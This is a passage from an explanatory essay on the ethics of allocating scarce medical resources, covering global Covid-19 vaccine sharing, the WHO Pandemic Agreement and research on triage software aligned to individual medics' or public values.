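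The rulings about discrimination come closer to judging values. A ban on treating disabled people's lives as worth less is a moral position, and legislatures wrote it into law partly because majorities had so often ignored it. When Oregon's survey or Alabama's plan conflicted with the ban, it was reasonable for the ban to win, either because it is right or because people had good grounds to bind themselves to it in advance. An agency's decision adds little to those reasons beyond authority. American law in the 1960s would have given a disabled patient in Seattle almost no protection, and the fact that the committee's choices were lawful did not make them fairer.

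In all three disputes, officials or judges removed something that lowered disabled people's priority but kept the chance of survival as an acceptable criterion. The complaints were about whether a rule discriminated, so a criterion that passed this test could remain however many people it saved or failed to save. The outcomes therefore don't show agreement on the best way to allocate scarce beds.

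## Fellow citizens or everyone: sharing vaccines between countries

In each of these disputes, a court or a federal agency had legal power over the people who wrote the rule, but nobody had comparable power over the governments that bought Covid-19 vaccines. Critics called it "vaccine nationalism" when governments secured doses for their own populations first, but *Between the High Ideals and Reality* doubts that this broke any rule of international law. Human rights treaties mostly concern a state's duties to its own population, and a UN committee recognized that states give "some priority" to their own citizens. Governments had to decide how much priority to give, and so whether "we" meant a nation or humanity.

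### Who got the doses

Rich countries ordered vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. By early 2021 the United States had reserved more than 1.2 billion doses, between three and four per resident, as Clarke, Roope and colleagues (2021) report in *Public opinion on global rollout of COVID-19 vaccines*. Canada had commitments for more than nine per person. Most of the vaccines required two doses. Some of the excess was insurance, since a government that ordered from a single company might have ended up with nothing. But the orders also gave these governments priority for whichever vaccines succeeded.

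COVAX, a scheme for buying vaccines jointly, was supposed to get the rest of the world a place in that queue. *Voluntariness or legal obligation?* describes it as led by the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi, and CEPI, a coalition that funds research on new vaccines. Under WHO's plan, every country would first receive enough vaccine for 3 percent of its people, then more in proportion to its population until all countries had enough for 20 percent.

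COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it reached its first billion only in January 2022. It had delivered nearly two billion when it closed at the end of 2023, many of them too late for the worst waves. Rich buyers had ordered first, and India, where COVAX's largest supplier was based, restricted exports in spring 2021 to deal with its own epidemic. *Public support for global vaccine sharing in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Geissler, Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that by September 2021 at least 72 percent of people were fully vaccinated in each of the ten countries with the highest rates, compared with under 2 percent in the ten with the lowest.

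Estimates of how many deaths unequal sharing caused depend on the alternative it is compared with. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson and colleagues, 2022) uses an epidemic model to estimate that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its population by the end of 2021. The calculation adds doses in countries that fell short without taking any from other countries, so it includes deaths caused by the overall shortage of vaccine as well as deaths caused by unequal sharing.

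In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic*, Moore and colleagues (2022) estimated that sharing the existing vaccine supply equally between countries would have averted about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or about 3.8 million if rich countries had also kept their restrictions in place for longer. Both estimates assume that poor countries' clinics could have used the extra doses promptly. They also depend on how many Covid-19 deaths those countries failed to record, which is hard to know.

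### Sending doses where they prevent the most harm

Before any of this happened, Emanuel and colleagues (2020), in *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*, had objected to COVAX's plan to share doses by population. Two countries of the same size can have very different epidemics, and nobody would distribute HIV drugs without considering how many people in each country had HIV. Their Fair Priority Model sends each batch where it would prevent the most harm, in three phases:

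- Phase 1 aims to prevent deaths, especially early ones, and other lasting damage to health.
- Phase 2 adds economic harm. It considers how much each dose would raise national income and how much it would reduce the poverty gap, which measures how far poor people's incomes fall below a fixed line.
- Phase 3 aims to stop transmission. Countries where the virus is spreading fastest go first, but every country eventually gets enough doses to halt it.

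The world might move from phase 1 to phase 2 once Covid-19 was costing about as many years of life as influenza.

To compare countries in phase 1, Emanuel and colleagues count the years of life lost in each death. They use the same life expectancy for everyone of a given age, based on the lowest death rates observed anywhere. Suppose a batch of vaccine could avert 100 deaths in a rich country, among people with 12 years left on this scale, or 60 deaths in a poor country, among younger people with 35 years left. The batch would save 1,200 years of life in the rich country and 2,100 in the poor one, so the poor country would get it. If officials used local life expectancy instead, and the people in the poor country could expect only 20 more years, the totals would be equal. If officials counted only deaths averted, the rich country would get the batch.

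*Combatting Covid-19* calls the model "gratuitously and unethically selective" because it treats premature deaths as more urgent than later ones. John Harris makes the same objection to counting life-years. Emanuel and colleagues cite surveys in which people judged early deaths worse, and add that they are more common in poor countries. Their evidence is real but selective, since the Londoners who discussed age and triage disagreed. *Combatting Covid-19* also complains that the model contains remarkably little about allocation between countries. That seems wrong, because the model's measures are meant to compare the benefit of a dose in different countries.

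Another objection is that the model penalizes success. A country that suppressed the virus through economically damaging closures would have few deaths left to prevent, so it would wait behind one that let the virus spread. Emanuel and colleagues reply that the people at risk often had little say in their government's response, and that doctors treat smokers who get lung cancer. Any economic damage the closures were still doing would count in phase 2. For similar reasons, Emanuel and colleagues would rarely withhold vaccine from an unjust government, but might if a ruling elite was keeping the doses for itself.

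The strongest case for COVAX's simpler rule is practical. Clarke and colleagues cite a modeling study suggesting that sharing doses by population would avert close to the maximum possible number of deaths. Population figures are also hard to dispute, whereas the Fair Priority Model requires forecasting deaths, choosing a poverty line and deciding how much poverty matters compared with national income. Emanuel and colleagues reply that simple measures "fail to measure what morally matters." But if a simple rule saves nearly as many lives, its simplicity matters a good deal in an emergency. The modeling dates from September 2020, so it could not reflect how differently countries' epidemics would develop.

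### Keeping enough to end the emergency

Governments had bought most doses for their own residents, and Emanuel and colleagues did not expect those governments to be impartial. In a 2020 article, they argued that a government could keep no more doses than it needed to hold the reproduction number below 1, meaning that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. It should release any further doses that could prevent substantial harm in countries where the virus was still spreading.

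In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021), Emanuel and several of the same colleagues proposed a different threshold. Under their Fair Priority for Residents framework, a government may keep the doses it needs to bring deaths down to the level of a bad influenza season, as long as it also takes reasonable public health measures. Societies accept that level of risk without declaring an emergency or imposing severe lockdowns.

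In a hypothetical country, a bad influenza season kills 10,000 people, and Covid-19 would kill 40,000 over the same period even with masks and contact tracing. If 20 million doses would reduce Covid-19 deaths to 10,000, the government may keep those doses. It should then start sharing, even if another 20 million doses would save 4,000 more residents.

The two thresholds can lead to different decisions. Once a country has vaccinated most of its old people, infections may rise while deaths stay low. The 2020 limit would let the government keep vaccinating its residents, but the influenza standard would require it to share doses. Just after a peak, when infections are falling but many people are still dying, the influenza standard is more permissive.

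People who think borders should not matter at all criticize the framework. *Stockpiling Basic Medical Equipment for Public Health Emergencies* summarizes Nicole Hassoun's view that residence and nationality are ethically irrelevant to who gets scarce supplies. Under the framework, until a country reaches the threshold, its government may use a dose to prevent one death at home even when the same dose could have prevented three abroad.

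Cécile Fabre, one of the philosophers behind the framework, answered this kind of objection in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021). In her view, the most plausible case for priority is that people who live together under the same state's authority owe one another something extra. This extra duty does not depend on ethnicity or shared culture, so a Kenyan living in Britain would count as one of "us." The case resembles the argument for drawing political boundaries around people with ties of solidarity.

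Fabre's argument supports some priority for residents but doesn't explain why that priority should end once the risk falls to that of a bad influenza season. *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* calls this standard "nonarbitrary" because people already accept that risk. But they accept it for themselves, given what they would have to give up to reduce it further. The standard does give officials a figure they can look up, but it isn't obvious that the same figure should determine how many deaths abroad people may allow while reducing their own risk to that level.

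The framework's defenders also reject several reasons a rich country might give for keeping more, such as having developed the vaccine or paid for it through taxes. The claim about development is weaker than it looks because developers had help from abroad. David Reddy, who heads the drug industry's international federation, says in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) that vaccines were developed so quickly partly because Chinese scientists had put the virus's genome in a public database in January 2020.

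A more serious reason for a country to keep doses is to end its economic and social burdens. *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* points to unemployment, hunger and children dropping out of school, and argues that there may be no clear yes or no answer to whether vaccine nationalism is immoral. But poorer countries also had these problems, and less money to deal with them.

### Putting compatriots first

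Stronger defenses of national priority hold that justice requires redistribution only within a country. *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice* quotes the philosopher Brian Barry, who thought that trade does not create duties of fair play, however much both sides benefit. Fellow citizens share laws and political institutions as well as trade. Some nationalists add that no existing international institution could enforce redistribution.

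*EU's Ordering of COVID-19 Vaccine Doses* similarly holds that each government is responsible for its own population, and argues that the European Union should therefore have ordered more doses. It argues that Europeans would probably not accept an additional 100,000 deaths to prevent 100,000 elsewhere. It also cites Volker Erb, a German legal scholar who considers it a crime for the federal government not to obtain vaccines as fast as it can.

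Emanuel and colleagues answer that ties between citizens justify some, but not absolute, priority. People in different countries also share institutions, and governments have some responsibility for basic health care beyond their borders, particularly in a global emergency. Favoring citizens is also easiest to defend when the choice is between 100,000 deaths at home and 100,000 abroad, because impartiality gives no reason to prefer either side.

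In many real choices, some people stood to benefit far more from a dose than others. Suppose a dose has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a death if it goes to an 80-year-old at home, 1 in 20,000 if it goes to a healthy 25-year-old at home, and 1 in 200 if it goes to a 70-year-old abroad. An impartial official and a nationalist would both vaccinate the 80-year-old first. To justify vaccinating the 25-year-old next, the government would have to value a resident's life at more than 100 times a foreigner's. Vaccinating young people also protects those they might infect, which would lower this figure. So even a strong preference for compatriots can require sharing doses before everyone at home has had one.

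A nationalist can reply that the doses belong to the public, and that officials have no right to give them to other countries. Whether officials have that right depends partly on what the public wants.

### What people said they would give

In November and December 2020, Clarke and colleagues asked 8,209 adults in seven rich countries whether their government should donate some of its vaccine to poor countries. These respondents were part of the 13-country survey on who should be vaccinated first.

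| Country | Donate some doses | Donate at least 10% of doses | Donate none | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 51% | 41% | 20% | 27% |
| Canada | 56% | 41% | 20% | 22% |
| France | 48% | 37% | 20% | 28% |
| Italy | 54% | 41% | 15% | 28% |
| Spain | 55% | 43% | 15% | 23% |
| United Kingdom | 51% | 37% | 26% | 22% |
| United States | 52% | 41% | 17% | 25% |

Supporters of donating vaccines outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every country surveyed. In *Most people support sharing vaccines with other countries*, Clarke, Roope and Duch emphasize that over 70 percent of supporters wanted to give at least 10 percent. That figure is accurate, but it excludes respondents who opposed donating or were unsure. When all respondents are counted, no country had a majority in favor of giving 10 percent or more.

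People also rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with three principles for sharing vaccines. In every country they agreed most with giving priority to those in greatest need (70 to 80 on average), then to those who could not afford vaccines (62 to 70). Giving priority to the country that had developed the vaccine came last, with averages between 28 and 58.

Clarke and colleagues did not ask when the donations should happen. Someone could support giving away a tenth of the doses and still want every fellow citizen vaccinated first. Most Americans wanted their fellow citizens vaccinated first when another survey asked them in April 2021. The timing matters because a dose that arrives after the wave has passed saves far fewer people.

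German researchers asked about a more direct choice in autumn 2021, when rich countries were starting to give boosters. In *Correlates of support for international vaccine solidarity during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 48 percent of 2,019 respondents preferred to give doses to people in less developed countries, while 33 percent preferred to use them as boosters at home. In the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, most of the more than 10,000 German respondents also opposed global inequality in vaccination. They supported contributions about as large as the most generous any country had made, but probably still smaller than a successful global campaign would need.

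In China, 75.6 percent of 10,000 adults favored supplying other countries before meeting domestic needs, according to *Attitudes Toward the Global Allocation of Chinese COVID-19 Vaccines*. But the Chinese government had publicly promised to share its vaccines, which may have influenced the answers.

Something similar may have happened in the United States during the 2009 influenza pandemic. *US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries* reports that about 77 percent of Americans then thought their government should donate 10 percent of its vaccine or more, nearly twice the share in 2020. The 2009 question stated that the government was already donating 10 percent, so many respondents may have been approving of an existing policy. If so, governments that cite a lack of public support for donation have some power to create that support.

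Governments gave less weight to need than their citizens did in these surveys. WHO asked rich countries to postpone boosters so that poorer ones could give first doses, but the rich countries gave boosters anyway. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* attributes this partly to politicians' belief that donations were unpopular and might lose them votes. The German results suggest that this belief was too pessimistic in Germany. However, respondents gave up nothing by saying yes in a survey, and they might have felt differently if a parent's booster had been delayed.

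### An agreement waiting for its annex

On May 20, 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which aims to make sharing less dependent on goodwill. Its principles include both the sovereign right of states to make their own laws and "solidarity with all people and countries" (WHO, 2025), but the agreement does not rank the two.

The most specific promise is in Article 12 of the text that WHO put to its Assembly. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 percent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to "public health risk and need," with particular attention to developing countries.

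A fixed share differs from both of Emanuel's proposals. Under the residents framework, a rich country can keep all its doses until it reaches the threshold, whereas a fixed share would start reaching vulnerable people elsewhere with the first batches. But 20 percent is modest when more than four-fifths of the world's people live outside high-income countries. Their countries would have to compete with richer buyers for the other 80 percent.

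Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries, complains that outside Article 12 the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments. Governments must promote the transfer of vaccine technology, for example, but only "as mutually agreed," which the text defines as willingly undertaken.

Article 12 cannot take effect without an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which would set out how countries share samples and genetic data and what they get in return. Governments postponed negotiating the annex so they could adopt the agreement. According to KBIA, richer countries want scientists to be able to use new data quickly and easily. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will receive the resulting products, and some propose a closed database whose users must sign contracts with WHO.

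Restricting access to a pathogen's genome could delay a vaccine for everyone, but a country that publishes the genome without conditions has nothing left to bargain with. The all-affected principle would give people in poor countries a say in how rich countries use their vaccines, and control over genome data is one of the few ways their governments can get that say.

The negotiators missed their original deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how its advisory group should work. The ninth round ended on November 13 without an agreed text, though the Brazilian co-chair said there had been significant progress, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser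 l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the May 2027 Assembly as the target for having the annex ready.

Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, although some news reports say they already have. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force, as MyJoyOnline notes. The United States, which had reserved more than a billion doses in the last pandemic, took no part in making the agreement after announcing its withdrawal from WHO, according to *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest*. If another pandemic begins before the agreement is in force, the 2025 resolution urges governments to follow it voluntarily.

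## Triage and allocation systems built to follow human values

Emanuel's plan for sharing vaccines would have required a good deal of calculation, which software can do in seconds. Researchers have built systems that try to make life-and-death trade-offs as particular people would, but somebody still has to choose whose values go into them. Two early designs pooled answers from online surveys. The US military has since paid for a third kind, in which each copy of the software follows one person's values.

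### A vote among models of voters

Players of the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, judged a limited number of invented crashes, so a real car could face one that none of them had seen. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) proposes predicting how the players would have voted on such a crash, using the answers of 1.3 million people.

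The model represents each outcome as a list of numbers, *x*, recording features such as how many children or doctors it involves and whether they are crossing legally. From each player's answers, it estimates a list of weights, *β*, one for each feature. The player's score for an outcome is *β · x*, the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Since people answer inconsistently, the model treats each choice as a noisy reading of these scores. The probability that a player prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is Φ(*β* · (*x* − *y*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is one-half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as *x*'s score rises further above *y*'s.

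Polling 1.3 million models during a crash would take too long, so the next step is to average everyone's weights into a single list. When a new dilemma comes up, the software picks the outcome with the highest average score.

Noothigattu and colleagues used a theorem to justify relying on the averaged model at that point instead of holding a vote. One outcome dominates another if every ranking that puts it higher is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. Under the averaged model, the highest-scoring outcome dominates all the others. A broad family of voting rules always elects such an outcome. This family includes the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. Designers therefore don't have to choose among those rules, each of which has some flaw under Arrow's theorem.

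But averaging can override a majority here, as it can in the survey's own results, because players who answer very consistently get larger weights. Suppose three players have weights of +3, −1 and −1 for sparing the young. The average is +0.33, so the software saves the younger person, although two of the three players would save the older one. Noothigattu and colleagues found that averaging agreed with a Borda count among the individual models about 98 percent of the time for two options and about 95 percent for ten. The problem was therefore rare in their data, but it would still occur in a system that made millions of decisions.

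This system's values come from the people who chose to play the game. Its designers could have averaged the preferences of only the players from the country where a car was driving, which would have produced different results in, say, Japan and France. They presented the system as a demonstration, and it seems never to have controlled a car. No earlier rule for such crashes existed for comparison, so nobody can say how many outcomes the system would have changed.

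### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange is for patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two patients can swap donors if each one's donor matches the other. An algorithm searches the pool for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets allow the same number, so the exchange needs a way to break the tie.

In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public judgments to guide kidney allocation. They first asked people which facts about a patient should count, and from the answers chose three: age, how much the patient drank before falling ill, and whether the patient had other serious health problems. Each had two levels, which made eight kinds of patient. Nearly 300 online respondents then saw a series of pairs of patients and said which patient in each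 pair should get a kidney.

The researchers used these choices to estimate a weight, *w*, for each kind of patient. The probability of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ). For example, if one kind has a weight of 1 and another has 0.25, 80 percent of choices should favor the first. The algorithm still maximizes the number of transplants first, then picks the set of patients with the highest total weight.

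In simulations, the rule gave kidneys more often to young, healthy patients who rarely drank and less often to the groups that respondents ranked low. The exact weights mattered little as long as the order of the eight kinds of patient stayed the same. One reason may be that when two tied sets differ by one patient each, only the order of those two patients counts. The rule was tested only in simulation, and the study did not change the rules of any working exchange.

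This design is more cautious than the car system, because public opinion cannot reduce the number of transplants. But the researchers chose that limit themselves, and they decided which of the suggested facts to use. The survey couldn't show why respondents gave heavy drinkers lower priority. They may have expected a drinker's new kidney to fail sooner, or thought a drinker deserved one less, as some members of the Seattle committee might have.

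### One system for each medic

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) that research teams had begun work on a program called In the Moment. The program started with battlefield triage, where a medic may have several casualties and too little time or equipment to treat them all.

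Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* why the program tries to match individuals. Designers usually train decision software on correct answers or on what trusted experts agree about. This works for diagnosing a broken engine, but two experienced medics can agree on every medical fact and still treat different patients first. If one always treats the worst injured and the other always tries to save the most people, an average of their choices matches neither medic. The program avoids having to combine people's values by following one person at a time, although DARPA also mentions aligning systems with groups.

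*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a program that aims to get people to delegate difficult decisions to algorithms. It defines trust as a person's willingness to do so. Most research on trust in machines examines how often they make mistakes, whereas this program studies whether the machine shares the person's values and habits of mind.

The main evaluation measured four such attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define as follows:

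- Merit focus: how far someone gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus: how far someone gives priority to patients with closer ties to his or her own military unit.
- Personal safety: how far someone puts his or her own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay: whether someone prefers to look for more casualties or to keep treating the ones already found.

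Other teams in the program measured different attributes. Cohn and colleagues describe one for saving as many lives as possible and another for favoring patients who will function well afterward. These reflect the two sides of an old dispute over whether to count lives or adjust for their quality, but here the answer is specific to each medic.

Researchers profile a medic by presenting short invented scenarios with hard choices. Cohn and colleagues record each attribute as a probability distribution, because the same person may favor survival strongly in one scenario and weakly in the next. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 scenarios per person, but they used fewer and applied a statistical smoothing method to estimate each full distribution from a small number of answers. To compare a medic with the software, they calculate the distance between the two distributions,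 where zero means a perfect match.

Smoothing a few answers into a curve doesn't add information about the medic. A profile based on ten choices may look as detailed as one based on fifty and still be wrong.

### Steering a language model to a profile

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested whether written instructions could give a language model a medic's priorities when it makes triage choices. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing with a current patient, favoring the morally deserving, and doing the most good overall. They labeled the possible choices as high or low on an attribute.

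In one scenario, an ambulance worker has loaded a wounded man when she learns that he is an armed robber and that the clerk he shot is inside the store, hurt just as badly. The ambulance can carry only one person. Keeping the robber aboard counts as placing a high value on continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk counts as placing a low value on it.

Hu and colleagues gave the model a definition of the attribute and told it to decide as someone high or low in that attribute would. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, they also sampled each scenario ten times, five with the high instruction and five with the low one. If the target is high, an option gains a point for each answer it gets under the high instruction and loses a point for each answer it gets under the low one, so the score measures how much the instruction changes the answers. Suppose option A gets three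 of the five high answers and four of the low ones, while option B gets two and one. A scores −1 and B scores +1, so the software chooses B, even though the model chose A more often under the high instruction.

| Model | Method | Correct for high targets | Correct for low targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | No instruction | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | Instruction only | 79.6% | 76.1% |
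| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | Instruction and ten samples | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| Falcon (7 billion parameters) | No instruction | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| Falcon (7 billion parameters) | Instruction and ten samples | 46.5% | 48.9% |

Most models improved a good deal, but Falcon did not. An answer counted as correct if it matched the choice that the scenario's writer had labeled high or low. The study did not compare the models with any medics. Three of the six attributes had eight scenarios or fewer.

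*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for comparing such systems side by side. Its instruction for high moral desert directs the model to favor patients "injured while assisting others or those blameless for their injuries." In one example, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. Without the instruction, the model chooses to treat the thief first because of his injuries, but with it the model chooses the other person, citing greater "moral merit."

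Across four language models, the instruction raised average accuracy from about 50 percent to between 66 and 75 percent. A model without instructions scores about half regardless of its values, because it gives one answer per scenario, which is right for either the high target or the low one. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one attribute at a time and did not connect their results to patient outcomes.

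*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method in which the language model sees a few scored examples, then scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1. The method then uses simple arithmetic, rather than the model, to choose the option whose scores are closest to the person's profile.

Suppose a medic can treat either a member of her own unit or a stranger who was hurt while rescuing others. The model scores the first option 1.0 for affiliation and 0.4 for merit, and the second option 0.2 and 0.8. If her profile is 0.9 for affiliation and 0.3 for merit, the first option is 0.14 away from it (√(0.1² + 0.1²)) and the second is 0.86 away, so the software selects her comrade. For a medic with a profile of 0.1 and 0.9, and the same patients and injuries, the distances are 1.03 and 0.14, so the software selects the stranger.

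This makes the decision much easier to check, because anyone can look up the scores. It also exposes a gap, because in this form of the method a patient's chance of survival affects the choice only if the profile includes an attribute for it. Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from an internet forum and on ratings of chatbot replies. Kitware, a contractor, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its team used the same approach for triage in the program's first phase.

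Outside researchers have found problems with both the test and the steering. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported "frequent alignment errors" in the original 62 scenarios, which the researchers corrected and expanded to 200. Their own step-by-step method, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched 90.5 percent of high targets but only 68 percent of low ones. It would therefore imitate a medic with unusually low concern for an attribute less faithfully than one with high concern.

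*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families on 1,248 versions of emergency triage cases. It measured how heavily each model weighed missing a patient who needed urgent care against raising a false alarm. When the instructions stated no priority, this balance varied considerably between models, and even between settings of the same model, in ways clinicians could not easily have predicted. When the instructions stated a priority, all the Claude models shifted toward it, but generally not far enough. Such instructions worked better on more capable models, but the study concludes that users cannot assume they will work.

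A hospital or an army that never chooses a set of values for its triage system still gets one, and replacing the underlying model may change who is treated first.

### Sixty-four military medics

McVay and colleagues tested whether people would trust a system whose attributes matched their own. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. The researchers measured each participant's attributes from choices made in invented scenarios. Participants then saw the decisions of several decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each one. One decision-maker had a profile close to the participant's, another had a profile far from it, and a third was a baseline system that followed no profile.

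Participants gave higher ratings to decision-makers whose choices resembled their own. The correlation was .22 when the systems followed one attribute and .23 when they followed several, and both results were statistically significant. But a correlation of .23 means similarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the ratings (0.23² = 0.053). Each of the 64 people supplied four ratings in the second test, so the 256 ratings provide less independent evidence than ratings from 256 different people would.

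When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85 percent of the time. This is compatible with the rating result, which looks much weaker, because people use rating scales differently and a direct choice removes those differences. Participants also couldn't choose to keep the decision themselves, so even a medic who would never hand over triage to anyone had to pick one of the two. Kitware gives the program's second-phase target as 85 percent, up from 60 percent, and by this measure the program has reached it.

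Another of McVay and colleagues' results makes the case for individual profiles harder to judge. The gap between the aligned and baseline systems was larger than the variation in participants' own scores, so the baseline may have been an unusually poor match for everyone. If so, a single system that followed the average medic might have won most of the same choices, and the army wouldn't need a separate profile for each person. McVay and colleagues do not report this comparison, which would be the most useful one to run next.

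They also placed participants in a virtual reality version of a mass casualty event. The attributes measured beforehand predicted some of what participants did, including the order in which they treated people. This is some evidence that the profiles capture more than how people answer questionnaires.

These figures come from conference slides, which cite no published paper. The closest match by title is *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* that also starts from expert disagreement in triage. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a four-page conference paper, appeared a few months earlier. The 85 percent figure is provisional until a publication explains how the 64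 people's results were obtained.

British researchers ran their own trial at bases in Colchester and Oxfordshire in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement from the UK's defense science laboratory, Dstl, describes the method but gives no results. Participants reviewed the choices of a supposed lead medic and decided whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterward that the medic was an AI system. This kept general feelings about AI out of the answers, but the trial therefore measured trust in a colleague. Medics who know they are dealing with software might be less willing to let it decide.

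No army appears to use the software for real casualties. Kitware says the second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to delegate decisions without a human supervising each one, and extends the work to computer security.

### Why a medic's trust is not enough

These results don't show that a system is entitled to decide because medics trust it, since the evidence would look the same whatever the medics valued. Earlier research found that people mainly trust those whose moral judgments match their own, so a person with bad priorities will tend to trust software that copies them. The Seattle banker, for example, would presumably have been happy to delegate to a program that favored men who had provided for their families.

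The medics are also the people handing over the decision, while the casualties may die as a result of it. In the terms used for Seattle, the casualties have interests at stake but no standing. Shortland, Cohn and colleagues ran a pilot study that put 263 civilians with no medical training through simulated triage, but they were studying how trust forms without expertise and did not ask the civilians to judge the system as patients.

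A fairly simple experiment could test what patients would prefer. Researchers could show the same soldiers the same decisions and tell half of them that they are among the wounded, without saying which casualty they are or which unit the medic comes from. If that half still preferred the medic's own profile, the case for using it would be much stronger. The scenario would be plausible, since combat medics get wounded too.

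*An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* reports that the team on a separate battlefield triage project considered casualties, commanders and affected civilians, as well as medics, throughout the design. This goes further than asking only the operator, though considering people's interests is not the same as letting their values count.

### A dial for "we"

Affiliation focus expresses who belongs to "us" as a number. An operator of a system like this one could widen or narrow that group by moving the setting between 0.2 and 0.8, and a wounded stranger would have no way of knowing it had changed.

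International law already restricts that setting. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, and it forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality and similar grounds. A medic who treats a lightly wounded comrade before a dying prisoner breaks that rule, and software that copied her would break it too. The rule also counts against merit focus when merit focus puts a less seriously injured defender ahead of the soldier who attacked him. The rule is less clear when injuries are equally urgent, the case Dstl uses to explain affiliation focus.

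Researchers can measure a bias without approving of it. To study whether matching affects trust, they needed attributes on which medics differ, and loyalty to one's unit is an obvious candidate. Hu and colleagues also warn that people with bad intentions could use similar methods to align models with harmful aims, but a loyal medic could choose a high affiliation setting without any bad intentions.

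The best argument for individual profiles is that medics already decide by their own values. If software makes the same decisions a medic would have made, her patients lose nothing, and they may gain if it works faster. A single official profile would replace her values with those of a contractor or a general, who may know less about the situation. When experts disagree, making everyone follow one of them can also spread that expert's mistake to every patient.

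The argument for individual profiles holds only while the software assists the medic it copies. Dstl imagines using an experienced medic's principles to guide other practitioners, so that they could treat larger groups of casualties more quickly. One person's views would then govern decisions about patients whom that person never sees. The variety that justified individual profiles would disappear, and nobody would have chosen the views that replaced it through a public process.

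Disagreement among experts can also be a reason for a common rule. Germany's highest court, for instance, told parliament to protect disabled patients rather than leaving the matter to each doctor's judgment. An army could similarly fix the settings that rank patients by merit or affiliation at zero for everyone, while leaving other settings open. Whether to search for more casualties or stay with the present ones depends more on the situation, so the experience of the medic on the spot seems a better guide for that decision.

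A system that copies a medic's answers to a few timed scenarios may also copy prejudices that she would reject on reflection. *Position* (2026) includes survey questions about AI that allocates kidneys, and one option is a system that reasons as the respondent would want to with enough time and information. That is a better target than the medic's quick reactions, but it is harder to measure because someone has to decide which of those reactions she would give up.

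Written settings have one advantage over human judgment, which is that an auditor can read a profile, run a thousand cases through it and see who loses out. The labor leader in Seattle could not have said how many points he gave a candidate for having some religion. For audits to help patients, the people responsible would have to publish the settings and record every change.

Such records would be needed more if civilian hospitals adopted the technology, and Kitware lists allocating health care resources as one of the technology's possible uses. Some forum participants in Maryland wanted to keep out-of-state patients off ventilators. If the state's drafters had adopted that idea, critics could have read it in the framework. But a hospital that loaded an administrator's profile into its triage software could favor local patients without writing that preference into any rule.

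## Whose values shape general-purpose AI models

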